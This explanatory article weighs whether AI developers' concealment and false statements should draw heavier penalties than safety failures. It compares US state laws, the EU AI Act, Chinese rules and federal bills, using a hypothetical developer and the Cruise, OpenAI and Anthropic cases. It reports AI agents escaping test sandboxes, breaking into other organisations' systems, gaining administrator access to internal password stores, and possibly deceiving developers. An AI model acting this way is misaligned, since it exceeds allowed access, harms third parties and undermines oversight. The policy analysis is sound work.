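# Should regulators punish deception by AI developers more harshly than the failures themselves?

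## What does it mean to punish deception more harshly than failure?

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence require the companies that build it to take care and to be candid. Taking care means assessing what their models could do and keeping to a safety plan. Being candid means truthfully telling a government agency when something goes wrong. A company can break either duty while keeping the other, so legislators have to decide how severely to punish each breach. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and company accounts have faced that choice for decades. It became urgent for AI in July 2026, when OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and into another company's systems.

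The companies in question are frontier developers, which train the most capable models. US state laws identify them by the amount of computation they use in training, with a threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report any "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and send that office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally (CalMatters, *SB 53*, 2025). According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, developers must report incidents within 15 days under SB 53 and within 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027.

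### One escape, four responses

Suppose engineers at a frontier developer called Ostrel spend a weekend testing how well a new model can attack computer networks. They run the model as a group of agents, which are programs that plan and act over many steps on their own. The agents run inside a sandbox, a set of machines that should have no route to the internet, but somebody has left a route open. The agents find it, break into the servers of a small booking company, copy a file of passwords and go back to their task. The intrusion injures nobody.

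Suppose also that the law requires Ostrel to report such an escape within 15 days, though real law may not. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, pointed out that California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, and that three of the definition's four categories require actual harm. The other covers a model that uses deceptive techniques against its own developer to get around controls, but only if the event shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. They concluded that the OpenAI escape arguably fell outside all four.

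Four things could happen next. Ostrel may report at once, with an engineer reading the logs on Monday and the company telling the agency by evening what happened and what it does not yet know. It may never notice, because nobody reads the logs and the booking company does not spot the intruder. It may notice and stay silent, if the engineer tells a vice-president who has the route closed and lets the 15 days run out. Or it may lie to the regulator by writing in its next summary of internal risks that no agent has left a test environment.

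The failure is the same in all four. A failure is a safety incident or a breach of a safety duty, whether or not it hurts anyone. The open route and the break-in therefore count, even though the booking company lost only a file. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, likewise count both harmful events and near misses as incidents.

A self-report is a company's report of its own failure to a regulator before the regulator learns of it another way. If the booking company traces the intrusion and calls the agency on Tuesday, a full confession from Ostrel on Wednesday is cooperation but not a self-report.

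If Ostrel never notices its failure, it has deceived nobody. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, describes a real case in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The company says its staff reviewed 141,006 test runs in July 2026 and found that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents dating from April. It says that neither it nor the outside firm that supplied the test environment had known the machines could reach the internet. The two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the break-ins either.

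Concealment means knowingly withholding a failure that the law requires a company to report, or destroying evidence of it. If Ostrel stays silent, it conceals the failure from the moment it decides to let the reporting deadline pass. Without a reporting duty, its silence would be unattractive but would not count as concealment, though wiping the logs still would. A false statement means telling a regulator or the public something material that the speaker knows to be untrue or misleading. The definition includes misleading statements because a company can deceive with true sentences. The US Supreme Court distinguished pure silence from half-truths in *Macquarie v. Moab*, a 2024 securities case. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Sonia Sotomayor compared the two to a child who doesn't mention eating a whole cake and a child who tells the parents only that there was dessert. Ostrel would be telling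 a half-truth if it wrote to the agency that "a test briefly exceeded its planned scope".

Deception here covers both concealment and false statements by the company. If an AI model misleads its own developer, that counts as part of the failure.

Deception differs from error by scienter, a legal term that FindLaw's *Scienter* traces to the Latin for "knowingly". Suppose the Ostrel that never noticed the escape sends the agency the same summary as the lying Ostrel, stating that no agent left a test environment. The statement is false in both cases, but only the lying Ostrel knows it. California's legislature wrote this distinction into SB 53. An analysis by the California State Assembly records an amendment that exempted statements made reasonably and in good faith from the ban on false or misleading statements.

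The boundary of scienter is unclear, though. In securities fraud cases, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, counts deliberate recklessness as scienter along with intent to deceive, but not negligence. A vice-president who suspects what is in the logs and forbids staff to open them is somewhere near that boundary.

### Three policies that people confuse

"Punish deception more harshly" can describe at least three different rules. Suppose, using invented figures, that the regulator starts with a flat fine of $1 million for the escape, whatever Ostrel does afterwards. It could add a second penalty of $1 million for hiding or denying the escape. It could keep the flat fine but waive it for a company that reports the escape. Or it could set a maximum fine of $5 million for the lie and $1 million for the escape, and prosecute whichever offence it prefers.

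| What Ostrel does | Flat fine only | Extra penalty for the lie | Forgiveness for a report | Higher maximum for the lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports at once | $1m | $1m | nothing | $1m |
| Never notices, and the escape comes to light | $1m | $1m | $1m | $1m |
| Hides or denies the escape, and it comes to light | $1m | $2m | $1m | anything up to $5m |

Under the flat fine, a company that reports a failure is certain to pay, while one that hides it pays only if someone finds out, so a company can expect to pay less by staying silent. The penalties in the other columns are meant to correct that.

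American federal law already has this kind of extra penalty, which is separate from any penalty for what the lie was about. Under *18 U.S. Code § 1001*, anyone who knowingly and willfully conceals a material fact from the federal government by a trick or scheme, or makes a materially false statement to it, commits a crime that carries up to five years in prison (eight where terrorism is involved). In the table, the liar pays twice what the honest company pays, but the penalty for the lie alone is the same as the penalty for the escape. If the extra penalty were $100,000, the liar would still pay more in total, but the law would be treating lying as a tenth as serious as letting agents loose. Whether deception should cost "more than failure" can therefore have different answers, depending on whether the question is about the total penalty or the penalty for the lie alone.

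Forgiveness usually takes the form of a safe harbour, a rule that spares or reduces punishment for those who report promptly and in good faith. It creates the same $1 million gap between admitting a failure and being found out as the extra penalty does, but by lowering the penalty for developers who report and leaving the penalty for those who lie unchanged. A legislature could pass a safe harbour without making lies an offence.

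The higher maximum only raises what a court may impose. A judge who could fine a lying company up to $5 million might still fine it $500,000, half of what an honest one paid for its escape. The law can also set a high maximum for lying and still offer no leniency to companies that report their failures. A high maximum can even lead prosecutors to charge the lie and not the underlying act, as happened with Martha Stewart, the American businesswoman and television host. Stewart sold shares in a drug company the day before bad news about its cancer drug and saved about $50,000. Prosecutors charged her over what she later told investigators but never brought a criminal charge of insider trading. In the Los Angeles Times' *A Coverup Again Proves Worse Than the Initial Act*, a former federal prosecutor called this disappointing, because it is hard to judge whether somebody obstructed justice when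 nobody has established that there was a crime to hide.

Legislators can combine the rules. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes safe harbours for developers that report safety information and legal sanctions for negligent or deliberate misreporting. Because the sanctions cover negligence, they would also apply to some companies that have not lied.

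### Deterrence and learning

Penalties in this field are meant to deter failures, by giving developers a reason to prevent them, and to promote learning, so that regulators and other developers find out what went wrong and change what they do. California's legislature addressed both aims in one sentence of its findings, reproduced in *California SB 53 September 2025* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025). It wanted more transparency, but found that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care. Learning can be quick. Anthropic searched its own records because OpenAI had disclosed its escape, and then urged other developers to do the same.

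A fine for a failure can also discourage companies from reporting it. Wei and Heim, who studied reporting systems in nine safety-critical industries, found that systems built for both learning and accountability are rare because the two goals call for opposite designs. People won't voluntarily report to a regulator if they expect a fine to follow. Timothy Laseter, who teaches operations strategy at the University of Virginia, made the same point about AI in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (Buie-Moltz, 2026). He said the worst outcome would be companies hiding vulnerabilities for fear that a report would automatically bring punishment or a shutdown.

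Forgiveness has the opposite defect. If Ostrel knows that a prompt report wipes out the fine, it has less reason to pay somebody to check the sandbox on Friday afternoon. How much less depends on what it would lose, apart from fines, if a failure became known. Kolt and colleagues list damage to reputation, exposure to lawsuits, and the worry that competitors will keep quiet while the honest firm takes the blame. Waiving the fine leaves most of these in place, so a forgiven company still has some reason to take care, but also some motive to hide failures. Regulators can also reduce what a company loses by disclosure, as California did when it exempted incident reports from its public-records law.

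The extra penalty for lying can resolve the conflict only when a company knows about its failure. It makes reporting more attractive by comparison and leaves the penalty for the failure unchanged, but it also gives managers a reason to prefer not to know. Kolt and colleagues warned that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Arnold and Llerena described the same incentive. Where the duty to report arises only from a risk assessment, and no law sets a minimum standard for the assessment, a company does better to run a weak one or none. In the table, only forgiveness rewards Ostrel for opening the logs. If a company does open them, whether a penalty for lies changes its behavior depends on the size of the penalty and the chance of discovery, a calculation that needs separate treatment.

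### Who holds the evidence

The chance of catching deception is unusually hard to raise in AI. After a plane crash, the operator must preserve the wreckage and records, as Arnold and Llerena noted when they proposed a federal investigator for AI incidents, according to the news site Common Dreams. After an AI agent escapes, much of the evidence is on the developer's own machines. METR wants independent investigators to answer questions such as which safeguards were active, how the agent's reasoning developed during the incident, and whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, The Decoder reported. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

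*AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) argues that the public learned of the incidents disclosed over the summer only because the companies chose to reveal them, and that no independent institution would have found them otherwise. This is slightly too strong for the OpenAI case, because the company whose systems the agents entered had detected the intrusion and announced it five days before OpenAI said whose agents were responsible. It fits Anthropic's incidents well, since a victim may notice a break-in without being able to tell that the intruder was an AI model in a test, let alone why the test went wrong.

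The case for punishing deception more harshly follows almost directly from this. If the developer holds the evidence, its lies prevent regulators from overseeing it. The agency that receives Ostrel's false summary will not order the sandbox closed or warn the booking company, and other developers with the same open route will leave it open. Lying is also always a choice, whereas even a careful company can have a failure. A heavy penalty for lying therefore doesn't threaten honest developers, as long as courts can tell lies from honest mistakes.

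One argument against punishing deception more harshly is that an honest report does not help the people a failure has already hurt. If Ostrel's agents had shut down a hospital network over a weekend, a truthful report on Monday would not have treated the patients. A law that kept its harshest penalties for lies could also let a company cause one preventable disaster after another, as long as it reported them accurately and on time. Slabe (2026) argued in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that better reporting rules can reveal more of what happened but cannot mark the conduct itself as wrongful. Slabe proposed making it a crime for a company to fail to prevent serious harm by an AI system, unless the company proves it took reasonable precautions. The developer would bear the burden of proof because it has the evidence, which is also the main reason to punish it for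 lying.

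## Do today's AI laws punish lies more than failures?

Most AI laws do not punish lies more than failures. California, New York and Illinois each set a single maximum fine, whether a frontier developer breaks its own safety framework, fails to report an incident or makes a false statement. The European Union's AI Act sets one maximum for all breaches by developers of general-purpose models. For other AI companies, its maximum for misleading a regulator is lower than its maximum for breaking a safety rule. Two bills in the US Congress would count fines by the day, so staying silent for a long time could cost a company more than a brief failure. China's rules on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which are not specific to AI, call for heavier punishment of some companies that hide incidents.

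| Law or bill | Breach of a safety duty | Failure to report an incident | False statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force) | $1m per violation | $1m per violation | $1m per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
| Illinois, SB 315 (signed July 2026) | $1m, then $3m for each later violation | $1m, then $3m | $1m, then $3m |
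| EU AI Act, Article 99 (AI systems) | 7% of turnover or €35m for banned practices; 3% or €15m for most other duties | No specific figure for providers | 1% or €7.5m, for misleading replies to regulators |
| EU AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | 3% or €15m | 3% or €15m | 3% or €15m |
| China, 2025 incident-reporting measures | Penalties under other laws | Heavier penalties under those laws if serious harm follows | Heavier penalties under those laws if serious harm follows |
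| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | $1m per day; $10m per day for defying an emergency order | $1m per day | $1m per day, for certain reports only |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US bill) | None | $2m per day | No separate penalty |

For large companies, the European limit is the higher of the two figures in each cell.

### One cap for three breaches

Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets out the penalties under California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Only the state's attorney general can sue for them, and each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million, depending on its severity. Because the limit applies to each violation, hiding a failure can cost more than reporting it. Suppose Ostrel's framework promised to keep test machines off the internet, and the escape was serious enough for the law to require a report. If Ostrel reports it, the company has committed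 one violation, breaking its framework, and risks $1 million. If it stays silent and then denies the escape in its summary for the state, it has committed three violations and risks $3 million. A court could still fine Ostrel less for the lie than for the open route, because the penalty clause doesn't rank one above the other.

Ostrel may also pay nothing for the failure, because SB 53 sets no fine for an incident as such. A California State Assembly committee noted in its analysis that the bill prescribes no particular standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risk. If Ostrel's framework never mentioned the sandbox, Ostrel would have broken no promise, and it would be fined only if it stayed silent or lied about the incident. In that case, California punishes deception more harshly than failure only because it does not punish the failure at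 all. A developer can make this outcome more likely by writing a vaguer framework.

The ban on false statements covers more companies than the penalty does. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A smaller company that trained a frontier model and lied about it would break the law without risking this fine, and the same is true in New York and Illinois.

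The good-faith exception also covers only statements that were reasonable as well as sincere. A manager who sincerely told the state that no agent had escaped, without having checked, could therefore expose the company to as large a penalty as one who lied. That standard is closer to negligence than to scienter. If California raised its maximum penalty for false statements without changing the exception, the increase would apply to careless statements as well as lies.

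The Assembly committee's September 2025 analysis lists a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet its opponents' concerns. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, and for the biggest developers it is a much smaller share.

New York took the same approach. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to change it, and signed the changes on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The changes cut both maximum penalties to a tenth, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amending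 bill, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, lists the same four breaches as California's clause, including failure to publish a required document, and applies the same maximums to all of them.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). The enacted law, Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, uses New York's figures and adds a fifth breach, not having the required independent audit. The version the state Senate passed, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same good-faith exception as California's law and postpones the framework and audit duties to 2028.

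The higher limit for later violations could greatly increase what a company risks by lying. If a court counted the broken framework as Ostrel's first violation and the missing report and false summary as later ones, Ostrel would risk $1 million if it reported and $7 million if it hid and lied. But the penalty clauses do not define a "subsequent" violation, and a court might reserve the $3 million limit for companies that offend again after losing a case.

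Illinois has one fine specifically for false information, and it is small. Large developers must file a statement of their owners, addresses and contacts, and the state's emergency management agency can fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to correct false information in the statement. At that rate, the fine would take 1,000 days, almost three years, to reach the ordinary $1 million limit, although it is added to any other penalty.

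### The perjury dispute

California once considered punishing lies much more harshly than failures. SB 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to certify to a new state agency, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with the bill's safety duties. Perjury is a felony in California and carries up to four years in prison. The penalties for breaking the safety duties were civil, so an executive could have gone to prison for lying about a safety test but not for skipping it.

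Opponents, including the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that developers could face jail for failing to foresee how somebody would misuse their models. Part of the worry was that executives would have to swear they had met duties that depended on judgement, such as giving "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm. That is hard to judge because a model's abilities are difficult to predict even after testing.

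Wiener replied in an open letter in July 2024 that perjury covers only deliberate lies, so an honest mistake would not be a crime. He was right about the law, but this was less reassuring to an executive who feared that a prosecutor might later treat a bad forecast as a lie. In August 2024 he accepted amendments that replaced perjury with civil penalties, leaving the bill with no criminal penalties. He still maintained that opponents had misrepresented the provision, but said civil penalties were enough to deter lying to the government.

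Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after its perjury clause had been removed. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, set the same maximum civil penalty for false statements as for other violations.

### Lower fines for misleading answers in Europe

Article 99 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act sets three tiers of maximum fines for companies that make, distribute or use AI systems, and misleading a regulator falls in the lowest tier. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide annual turnover for practices that the Act prohibits outright, 3% for breaches of most other duties, and 1% for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a regulator's request. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the limits are €700 million, €300 million and €100 million. If a regulator asked that company for records that would prove a breach in the 3% tier, a misleading reply would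 raise its maximum fine by at most a third.

The low figure is easier to understand given how much the 1% tier covers. The tier applies whether or not a company knew its reply was wrong, so a company that accidentally leaves out a page falls into the same tier as one that forges the page. A legislature that wanted to punish lies heavily would have to separate the two. The AI Act instead leaves that distinction to regulators, who must consider whether the breach was intentional or negligent when they set each fine.

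The fine for an AI provider that fails to report a serious incident could vary between EU countries, because the 3% tier does not name this duty and member states make their own rules for infringements that Article 99 leaves out. A regulator might still apply the 3% tier by treating the failure to report as a breach of one of the duties it does name.

Honesty can reduce a fine. Article 99 requires regulators to consider how far the company cooperated and how the breach came to light, in particular whether the company reported it. The article doesn't specify how much these factors reduce a fine, so a company cannot calculate in advance what it would save by confessing. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, left the percentages unchanged, but it added a few duties to the 3% tier and eased the limits for companies somewhat larger than small businesses.

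Frontier developers answer for their models mainly under a different provision of the EU AI Act, *Article 101*, which covers general-purpose AI models. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, supplies misleading information or refuses access to a model. The maximum fine is therefore the same for a lie as for a failure, as in California, though it reaches €300 million for a company with €10 billion in turnover. Article 101 does not list self-reporting among the factors the Commission must weigh, so a developer that confesses has a weaker case for a lower fine than an ordinary AI company has under Article 99.

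### Heavier punishment for concealment in China

China's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, which its internet regulator issued in September 2025 and which took effect that November, come closer to a rule against deception. They call for heavier punishment of a network operator and the individuals responsible if the operator reports an incident late, fails to report it, misreports it or conceals it, and serious harm results. An operator that took reasonable precautions, handled the incident properly and reported it on time can receive lighter treatment or escape liability.

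These measures are still an imperfect template for AI. They concern damage to networks, systems and data, which would leave out much of what could go wrong with an AI model. They also group late reports with concealment, though a report can be late because of disorganization. The heavier punishment applies only when there is serious harm, so an operator that hid a near miss would not face it.

### Daily fines in the federal bills

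The United States has no single federal law aimed specifically at developers of highly capable AI, according to a mid-September Reuters report, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026). General laws fill some of the gap. Publicly traded companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is. A developer that made false claims about its sandbox could therefore be in more trouble with the Commission than one that had a poor sandbox but made no claims about it.

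The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would create federal duties much like those in the states. Its main ban on false statements covers only the transparency reports that developers publish when they release a model, and only statements that the developer knows are inaccurate or give a false impression. A second provision applies to the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years and at least $10 billion in AI spending. It would penalise material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports they send to the Commerce Department after an independent body has assessed their safety, whether or not the developer knew of them.

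Neither provision mentions false incident reports, but a company that knowingly lied in one would still be committing a crime. The reports would go to a federal department, so the general federal law against false statements would apply, with a maximum of five years in prison. That law would not ordinarily cover the reports that developers now send to California's Office of Emergency Services, a state agency. Moving incident reports to the federal level would therefore raise the penalty for lying in them, even if Congress wrote no new penalty.

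The bill's general maximum is $1 million per violation, and each day that a violation continues counts as a separate one. The maximum penalty therefore depends more on how long a violation lasts than on its type. If Ostrel's open route broke the company's framework from Friday to Sunday, Ostrel would risk up to $3 million. If it then withheld a required report for a year, it would risk up to $365 million more. The daily limit would be the same for both, but concealment usually lasts longer than the failure it hides. It is less clear whether a single false sentence in a published report counts as a violation on every day until the company corrects it.

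The heaviest penalties in the FRONTIER Act are for defying orders. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that defied the order would risk a penalty of $10 million a day. Anyone who defied it willfully could go to prison for up to ten years. A company that gave false information in its registration would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

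The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), introduced by Representative Nathaniel Moran, comes closest to punishing concealment alone. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous behaviour by their models, and the Commerce Department could fine them up to $2 million for each day of a continuing violation. The bill sets no penalty for the behaviour itself. It also bars governments from using a report to bring an enforcement action against the company that filed it, except to enforce the reporting duty. A regulator or a victim could still pursue the company with other evidence. A company that hid an incident could still be sued, and would also risk the daily fine. The bill has no separate penalty for a false report, so to punish one, a regulator would have to argue that it did not meet the duty to describe what happened.

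The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from enforcing their own rules on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind this clause targets. Neither bill had become law by mid-September 2026, and both will lapse unless Congress passes them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

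### When silence is lawful

A company can be fined for failing to report only those events it has to report, and each of the four categories in the three states' shared definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. The first is unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or their alteration or theft, if this results in death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk, which means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The third is loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to elicit it.

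If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of Ostrel's best model and nobody was hurt, Ostrel would have no duty under these laws to report the theft. California's legislature chose this result. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the same round of changes limited certain categories to incidents that actually result in harm and cut the maximum fine.

The fourth category applies only if a company finds that several conditions hold at once, so Arnold and Llerena doubted that it covered the OpenAI escape. The agents might have deceived their developer or simply used every available means to solve the task. The test arguably did not fall under the exception, because it was meant to measure hacking skill. The hardest condition to meet was increased catastrophic risk, since the break-in injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Arnold and Llerena objected that a company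 often cannot settle these questions without more information, which a reporting system exists to produce.

This gap limits what a heavier penalty for deception could achieve. If no law requires Ostrel to report the escape, even a hundredfold increase in California's fine wouldn't change what the company risks by staying silent. The state could still sue over the escape itself, but only if it found out. The fine for false statements would apply only if Ostrel said something false, such as denying the escape in its summary of internal risks.

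A narrow definition also gives a company a reason not to look closely. If Ostrel's engineers study the logs and conclude that the agents deceived them in a dangerous way, the company must report it. If they only close the route, they may never learn enough to have that duty. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident. The 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois starts earlier, when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. But even that deadline would not start if a vice-president made sure that nobody learned the facts.

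When a developer does have to report an event, the report can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. A developer could meet those requirements with a truthful paragraph that gave other developers almost no useful information. Arnold and Llerena listed questions about the OpenAI escape that such a report could leave unanswered, including how hard the sandbox was to escape and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

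Both federal bills would widen the duty to report. The FRONTIER Act drops the injury condition for weight theft and loss of control, but it does not define loss of control, so a developer could still argue that an escape did not qualify. The AI Incident Reporting Act covers attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access to systems. It exempts behaviour that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but a test of hacking skill is not a test of whether agents will break out, so Ostrel would probably have to report. The bill also covers near misses in which the developer's own safeguards did nothing to prevent harm. If Ostrel's agents had reached a hospital's network and caused no harm only because its servers happened to be switched off that weekend, Ostrel could have to report that too.

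## What happened when AI developers were accused of hiding failures?

The best-documented case of an AI company being fined for an incomplete account of a failure predates the frontier AI laws and involves Cruise, a self-driving taxi company. American authorities fined Cruise for what it told them about a crash, not for the crash itself. The 2026 cases, most of them about OpenAI, are still under investigation or before the courts.

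### Cruise

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise staff met state and federal officials the next day. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its conduct, found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff planned to play a video of the whole crash and let officials draw their own conclusions, but connection problems interrupted it in some meetings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). California's Department of Motor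 Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, said it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the full video.

| Date | Authority | Sanction | What it was for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | California DMV | Suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment | The crash and the reporting |
| 24 October 2023 | California Public Utilities Commission | Suspended Cruise's permit to carry passengers in driverless cars | Followed from the DMV's decision |
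| June 2024 | California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | The reporting |
| 30 September 2024 | NHTSA | $1.5 million, and at least two years of closer oversight | The reporting |
| 14 November 2024 | US Justice Department | $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement | The reporting |

Cruise's fines total $2,112,500, all for its reporting. Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop their charge after three years if Cruise kept to the terms. But earlier, in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel had blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead anyone.

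None of the fines was large for a subsidiary of General Motors. Under the Public Utilities Commission's December 2023 order, Cruise faced up to $1.5 million in fines for 15 days of incomplete disclosure. It first offered $75,000 and settled for $112,500. The $500,000 criminal fine is the usual federal maximum for a company that commits a felony, unless prosecutors can base a larger one on the gain or loss from the crime.

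The suspensions did Cruise far more damage. Within days it stopped running its driverless cars nationwide. Its chief executive resigned in November, and in December it cut about 900 jobs, roughly a quarter of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later, after spending more than $10 billion on it, citing cost and competition.

It is impossible to say how much of that loss was a punishment for deception. The DMV's two main grounds for the suspension were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It acted three weeks after the crash, once it had learned both that a Cruise car could drag an injured person along the road and that Cruise had been less than candid. The dragging might have been enough for a suspension even if Cruise had explained everything on 3 October.

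However, if the settlement counts along with the fines, Cruise probably paid more for the crash than for its account of the crash. Fortune reported that the company settled with the injured woman for between $8 million and $12 million, four to six times the total of the fines. But a settlement is compensation rather than a penalty, and Cruise's conduct after the crash may have increased the amount.

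The case also shows how an incomplete report can delay learning from a failure. Cruise's driverless cars stayed on San Francisco's streets with the same software for three weeks after the crash, while the DMV lacked the most important fact about it. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision.

### The attack on Hugging Face

More than 100 people at Cruise knew what its car had done before the company met with a regulator, whereas OpenAI says it learned what its agents had done from someone else.

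In July 2026, agents running on test versions of OpenAI's models spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. About 700 agents took part, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face announced the intrusion and told OpenAI. Five days later, OpenAI publicly identified the agents as its own. Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

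OpenAI then published a technical report on 26 August and let METR carry out its own investigation. It also reported the attack to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose AI models. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) explains that it is unclear whether European law required this. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation. That is not unreasonable, since a thin report can be a way of hiding something, but if OpenAI reported voluntarily, the investigation could make developers less willing to volunteer reports in future.

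OpenAI was slower in Australia, where an agent had broken into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. After discovering the breach, OpenAI waited a month to tell the government and then wrote to a general public inbox, according to Fischer and Presta. It apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner instead of waiting to finish its own investigation. Reporting laws set deadlines because early findings are often wrong, which always gives a company a respectable reason to wait.

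It is disputed whether OpenAI knew about the problem in July. On 29 September a public-interest law nonprofit sued it in a California court, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control and failed to rein them in, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. If OpenAI's account is right, it was silent before Hugging Face called because it didn't know, and its failure was one of monitoring, whereas the nonprofit's allegation would mean that it let a known danger continue.

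### California's lawsuit

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, announced an investigation in September. He served OpenAI with a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) on 30 September, and on 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business.

The California Attorney General's Office, in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, accused OpenAI of having "misled and endangered the public". The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it deceived the public by giving assurances of secure test environments and robust monitoring while breaking its own internal policies. The state made these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them to be true but does not know them first-hand, and it still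 has to prove them.

The state alleges in its complaint that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had got out, which leaves open whether the company was dishonest or careless. If it ignored the signs, it knew of the danger and could not honestly have kept promising constant oversight, but if it missed them, its promises were wrong without being lies.

The complaint covers many incidents besides the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists some of the complaint's other incidents, including those at RubyGems, a software code repository, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The agents also gained administrator access to important systems inside OpenAI,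 including the one that stores its passwords. OpenAI has warned dozens of organisations that its agents entered their systems.

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI had made only 27 of the incidents public, leaving more than 50 undisclosed. This may well have been lawful, even if it looks like concealment. Fischer and Presta wrote on 30 November that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition of a critical safety incident in the state laws. If none of the undisclosed incidents met it, OpenAI had no duty under those laws to report them. The omission would be more serious if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list, because that would be a false statement. Even if it was lawful, other developers cannot learn from incidents that never become public.

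The state also alleges that OpenAI "thwarted" its investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the state, OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) described this as an accusation of obstruction. It is the allegation closest to what Cruise admitted, because a subpoena creates a duty to answer even where no reporting law does. But Cruise gave a federal agency a report that left out the worst fact, whereas OpenAI gave the state the damaging number and is accused of withholding the details behind it.

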